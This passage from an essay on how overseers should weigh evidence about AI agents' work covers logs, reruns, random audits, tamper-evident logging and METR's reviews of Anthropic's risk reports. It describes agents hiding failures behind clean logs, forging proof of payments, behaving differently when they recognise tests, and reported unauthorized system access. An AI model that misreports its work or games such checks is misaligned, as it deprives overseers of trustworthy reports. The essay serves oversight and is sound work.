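| Clean log, rerun passes | 745 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Clean log, rerun fails | 39 | 118 | 25% |

Even if she had never opened the log, a passed rerun would have raised her belief that the agent succeeded from 80% to 99.5%. But the log is worth reading, because one that shows trouble lowers her belief to 17%. This agent seldom reports trouble after a success, so a log that shows trouble is much stronger evidence than a clean one.

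We can multiply the two ratios only if the rerun is independent of the log. Suppose that for one in ten of the failed tasks with clean logs, the rerun passes because it uses a faulty file left over from the agent's run. The rerun would then pass about 12% of these failures instead of 2%, and the probability that a task succeeded, given a pass, would be 98.1%. The remaining chance of failure would be about six times as high as the overseer thought.

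Asking another AI model to grade the log can't replace a rerun. As Kamitani and Shirakawa point out, a grader adds no evidence if it has no information beyond the material it grades.

### Estimating the 60%

The overseer can use negative controls to estimate how often failures produce clean logs. She gives the agent 100 tasks that she knows it can't complete, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, and counts the clean logs. If 60 are clean, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Her belief after a clean log would then be between 85% and 89%, so a rough estimate is enough here.

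She needs a larger test to estimate more precisely how often the rerun passes a broken program. If it passed two out of 100 programs that she knew were broken, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, not 2%. At 7%, the chance that a task had failed despite a clean log and a passed rerun would be 1.1% instead of 0.3%.

Failures caused by missing files may also differ from those in ordinary work, such as a repair that works for most bills but not for refunds. Guo and colleagues found that how often agents stayed silent about a failure varied with the obstacle, so a rate measured for one kind of failure may not apply to another.

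A strategic system, one whose behavior depends on whether it is being tested, can invalidate the estimate. Suppose the agent produces clean logs after only 10% of failures in tests it recognizes, but after 60% of failures in ordinary work. The overseer would calculate a ratio of 9.8 and become 97.5% confident, when she should be 87% confident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's own AI models, lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

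The overseer can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of real work, chosen after the agent has finished it. Suppose she checks 200 ordinary tasks and finds 40 failures, 24 of them with clean logs. From that sample she can estimate both her 80% prior that a task succeeded and the 60% chance that a failed task has a clean log. Her selection can't have affected how the agent did the tasks, because they were already finished. She has to check the work itself, because rereading the logs would miss the failures with clean logs.

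### Trusting a record too much

The British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches, which self-employed subpostmasters ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft. Reportedly, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Parliament quashed convictions from this period with an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

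The courts needed to consider how likely theft was, given a recorded shortfall. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of subpostmasters steal in a given year, theft leads to a recorded shortfall 95% of the time, and faulty software shows a shortfall in 2% of honest branches. A shortfall then raises the probability of theft from 1% to 32%, though someone who assumes that the software is never wrong will put it at 100%. A probability of 32% justifies examining both the branch and the software, but it is far too low to convict anyone.

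The number of cases was a warning. Mayer Brown counts only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become far less honest, or the Post Office's way of detecting dishonesty had changed. The convictions depended on Horizon, so they couldn't show that it worked, though each new one might have seemed to confirm it.

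The law made this mistake easier. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that Parliament then repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had set this requirement. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

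According to EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the burden then shifts to the party relying on the evidence. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults, while the subpostmasters had little more than their own word. In 2019, after about 550 of them sued together and gained access to technical records, a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls.

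Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. The changes it was considering would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The ministry had published no outcome by September 2026, and the presumption still appears to be in force.

Abolishing it would have drawbacks too. The Law Society Gazette reports the ministry's concern that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform, and mentions a bug in the court service's own software that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it seem lost.

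### Distrust that nothing can correct

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a clean record as a sign of guilt. In February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, told a congressional committee that there had been no sabotage by Japanese Americans in the state. He called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought it meant they were waiting to strike together. Sabotage would also have counted against them, so they were suspect either way. The government interned about 120,000 people, and a federal commission later found no documented case of sabotage by any of them.

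An overseer would be making Warren's mistake if she took a log full of errors as evidence that an agent was dangerous and a clean log as evidence that it was hiding something. No log could then count in the agent's favor. In the billing example, a log that shows trouble would lower her belief from 80% to 17%, so a clean log has to raise it at least a little.

This kind of suspicion rests on a sensible idea. Suppose a system is equally likely to be honest, deceptive in a way a test would detect, or deceptive in a way the test would miss. For simplicity, assume the test never flags an honest system as deceptive.

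| | Before the test | After a clean result | After a bad result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Deceptive and detectable | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deceptive and undetectable | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

A clean result is good news overall, because it lowers the total probability of deception from two-thirds to one-half. Someone who looks only at the bottom row could easily conclude the opposite, because the probability of undetectable deception rises from one-third to one-half.

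The clean result leaves the odds between honesty and undetectable deception at 1 to 1, because both always pass. Passing the same test a hundred more times wouldn't change this. If the overseer had started at 90% for honesty, 8% for detectable deception and 2% for undetectable deception, a clean result would rule out detectable deception and leave her at 97.8% for honesty and 2.2% for undetectable deception. To tell these two apart, she needs different evidence, such as a test that would catch what this one misses, or good reason to think the system can't conceal that much.

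A clean result is also no evidence of safety if no check was run. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. They would have raised no alarms whether the chats were dangerous or harmless, so the absence of alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1.

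### Asking the bank directly

Auditors have long had to judge records that an interested party supplies. A company that claims to have a million euros in the bank can show its auditor a bank statement, but it could have forged the statement. Auditors therefore write to the bank and ask it to reply to them directly. This procedure, called confirmation, works because a dishonest company usually can't make the bank lie.

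Asking a bank to confirm a company's balance fails as a check if the company can intercept the correspondence between the auditor and the bank. The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in December 2003, after Bank of America said that an account supposedly holding almost €4 billion for a Parmalat subsidiary did not exist. The subsidiary's auditors had asked for confirmation and received a forged letter on the bank's letterhead. They had reportedly sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, which gave its staff the chance to write the reply.

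Inspecting that letter more closely might have exposed the forgery, but a better forgery would have passed. If the auditors had sent the request themselves, to an address they had found independently, it would have helped however good the forgery was. Auditing standards now require auditors to keep control of the confirmation process.

An agent that reports having paid 40 invoices might offer a screenshot of the payments page as proof. The agent could have forged it, just as a company could forge a bank statement it hands to an auditor. The overseer can learn more by logging in to the payment service with her own account, which the agent can't use, and counting the payments. If she instead gets the figures through a program the agent wrote, she is still relying on the agent, much as Parmalat's auditors relied on the company when they sent their letter to the bank through its mailroom.

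Confirmation covers only the question asked. A bank can confirm that an account holds a million euros without knowing that the company has borrowed the money for a week, or that 40 payments from the account went to the wrong suppliers.

### Recording a finding before learning the context

Forensic examiners have also double counted evidence, as Omar did when he became surer about his river. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards. After seeing Mayfield's print, they found details in the blurred Madrid print that they might not otherwise have seen, then counted those details as evidence of a match.

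In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested how much context can influence such judgments. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in casework years earlier, but said that the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error. Three examiners now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one gave the same answer as before.

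Five people is a small number, but Dror and Greg Hampikian found something similar with DNA in 2011. The analysts in a rape case knew that one suspect had accused another, and they concluded that the accused man could have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Of 17 analysts who examined the same data without knowing about the case, only one agreed.

One remedy is for examiners to record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, and to note any later changes. Another is to report only what the evidence contributes. Under a 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, experts should state how probable their findings are given each side's account (which yields a likelihood ratio) and leave the prior probability to the court.

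Before opening a log, an overseer can likewise write down what she would expect to find after a success and after a failure. A colleague who doesn't know which agent did the work, or whether anyone suspects that agent, can then judge the log. These steps guard against using a prior twice, although the forensic experiments provide clearer evidence of the bias than of how much the remedies reduce it.

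They don't help when the evidence is too weak to correct a mistaken prior. Suppose another overseer thinks the billing repair only 20% likely to have succeeded. If both accept the ratio of 1.6 for a clean log, they move to 87% and 29%, so they still disagree almost as much as before. After the rerun passes, they are at 99.7% and 95%. Blind judging keeps both overseers from exaggerating the log, but they nearly agree only because of the rerun.

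### Random checks

An overseer with thousands of tasks can't rerun them all, but can check a random sample. If 5% of the tasks were faulty, 59 random checks would all come out clean only about 5% of the time, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048. So 59 clean checks are good evidence that fewer than 5% of the tasks are faulty. The probability that this is true isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common faults were likely to be before the checks.

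| Fault rate to rule out | Clean checks needed for about a 5% chance of missing it |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if a check catches every fault. If it catches only 80% of them, the overseer needs 74 clean checks to rule out a fault rate of 5%. She also has to choose the tasks at random, because a sample the agent suggests may contain only its best work.

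Random checks can change behavior as well as measure it. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where officials could steal money by claiming more materials than they used. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points. Much was still missing, even though officials knew auditors would come. An AI agent would respond this way only if its training or something else about how it works made it sensitive to the chance of a check.

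Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

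Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed that Claude could have reached the internet. In August 2026, while gathering material to share with METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that it had left out of that search, and these contained the fourth incident. The earlier search had provided no evidence about whether the omitted transcripts contained incidents.

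The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A targeted search made sense because, if each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 141,000 of the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 850 chance of including any of the four.

The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the scan worked, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of catching all four. The known cases may also have been easier to find than any that remain. And because Claude reviewed transcripts of other Claude models, a shared blind spot could affect both the behavior and the review.

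### Logs that reveal tampering

If somebody can edit a log, the overseer can't tell whether it has been changed. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the overseer regularly stores the latest one where the agent and its operators can't change it. In the 1990s, the company Surety did this for digital documents by printing a hash each week in the *New York Times*.

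A stored hash, like a camera's signature, can show that nobody has changed the entries since it was stored. It can't show that the entries were true to begin with or that every event has an entry.

The benefit of tamper-evident logging therefore depends on how false logs arise. Suppose that in the billing example, 10 of the 60 percentage points came from later edits and the other 50 from logs that were wrong from the start. Exposing every edit would then raise the ratio of a clean log from 1.6 to about 2, and belief from 87% to 89%. If later edits had accounted for 55 of the 60 points, exposing them all would raise belief to 98.7%.

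### When to open an inquiry

How likely a task is to have failed and whether the overseer should investigate it are separate questions. Suppose that missing a failure costs 50 times as much as a needless inquiry, and that an inquiry always finds the truth. If p is the probability of failure, she should inquire when:

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. After a clean log the chance of failure is still 13%, so she should look further even though she thinks the task was probably done. After a passed rerun the chance is 0.3%, and she can stop. If, in one failure out of ten, the rerun had relied on a file left over from the agent's run, as described earlier, the chance would be 1.9%, barely below the threshold.

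Out of 1,000 tasks, she would rerun the 904 with clean logs, then investigate the 157 that failed the rerun and the 96 whose logs showed trouble. These 253 investigations would uncover about 198 of the 200 failures. The other 55 or so would be needless, which is reasonable if missing one failure does as much harm as 50 needless investigations.

The threshold rises if inquiries are less reliable. An inquiry that caught half of the failures would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were above about 4%.

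Separating what she believes from what she does about it protects an overseer against both of the earlier mistakes. She can investigate a 2% chance of wrongdoing without accusing anyone, and an inquiry that finds nothing should lower her suspicion. Stronger measures need stronger evidence. In the invented Horizon example, a 32% chance of theft would easily have justified an inquiry, but there was still a 68% chance that the subpostmaster was honest.

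### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI company's models are safe depend mostly on evidence from the company itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) as low. The Next Web notes that the company had called this risk very low in February.

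A company has more reason to understate such a risk than to overstate it, so raising the rating is better evidence than lowering it would have been. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed. Readers can check any argument Claude offers, but its approval alone adds little evidence.

METR examined the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

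This case resembles the earlier example with three hypotheses. Clean test results could not distinguish honest models from models able to hide their aims, but evidence of limited capability could, because it made successful concealment less likely to begin with. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if every test result stays the same. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had raised a related problem. It also agreed that the risk was low, but warned that evaluations might not reveal some misaligned reasoning.

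Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low, and that METR would agree 90% of the time if it were low and 45% of the time if it were higher. METR's agreement is then twice as likely if the risk is low, so it should raise the reader's belief from 90% to about 95%. The 45% figure can't be very small when the reviewers doubt that the methods would reveal a higher risk.

The reviewers also depended on Anthropic for their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would conclude.

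Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. A veto would matter most if a company used it to block criticism and let praise through. This review contained serious criticism, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't using its veto that way in this case.

METR had more access for two further reviews, which it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators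 found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

Readers have to trust METR about that evidence. But METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike the buyer of Yudkowsky's closed box, who had to guess what the salesman was leaving out.

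Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its statements to be strong evidence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and suggests that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

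METR's record is a partial answer. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and found that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer's approval is more informative if the reviewer sometimes disagrees. The point about authority still stands, because a company can stop inviting a reviewer whose criticism does it too much harm.

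An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that outside reviewers could be more reliable if the people they check had less power over them. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. All these changes reduced the factories' power over the auditors, but the experiment made them together, so it can't show which mattered most.
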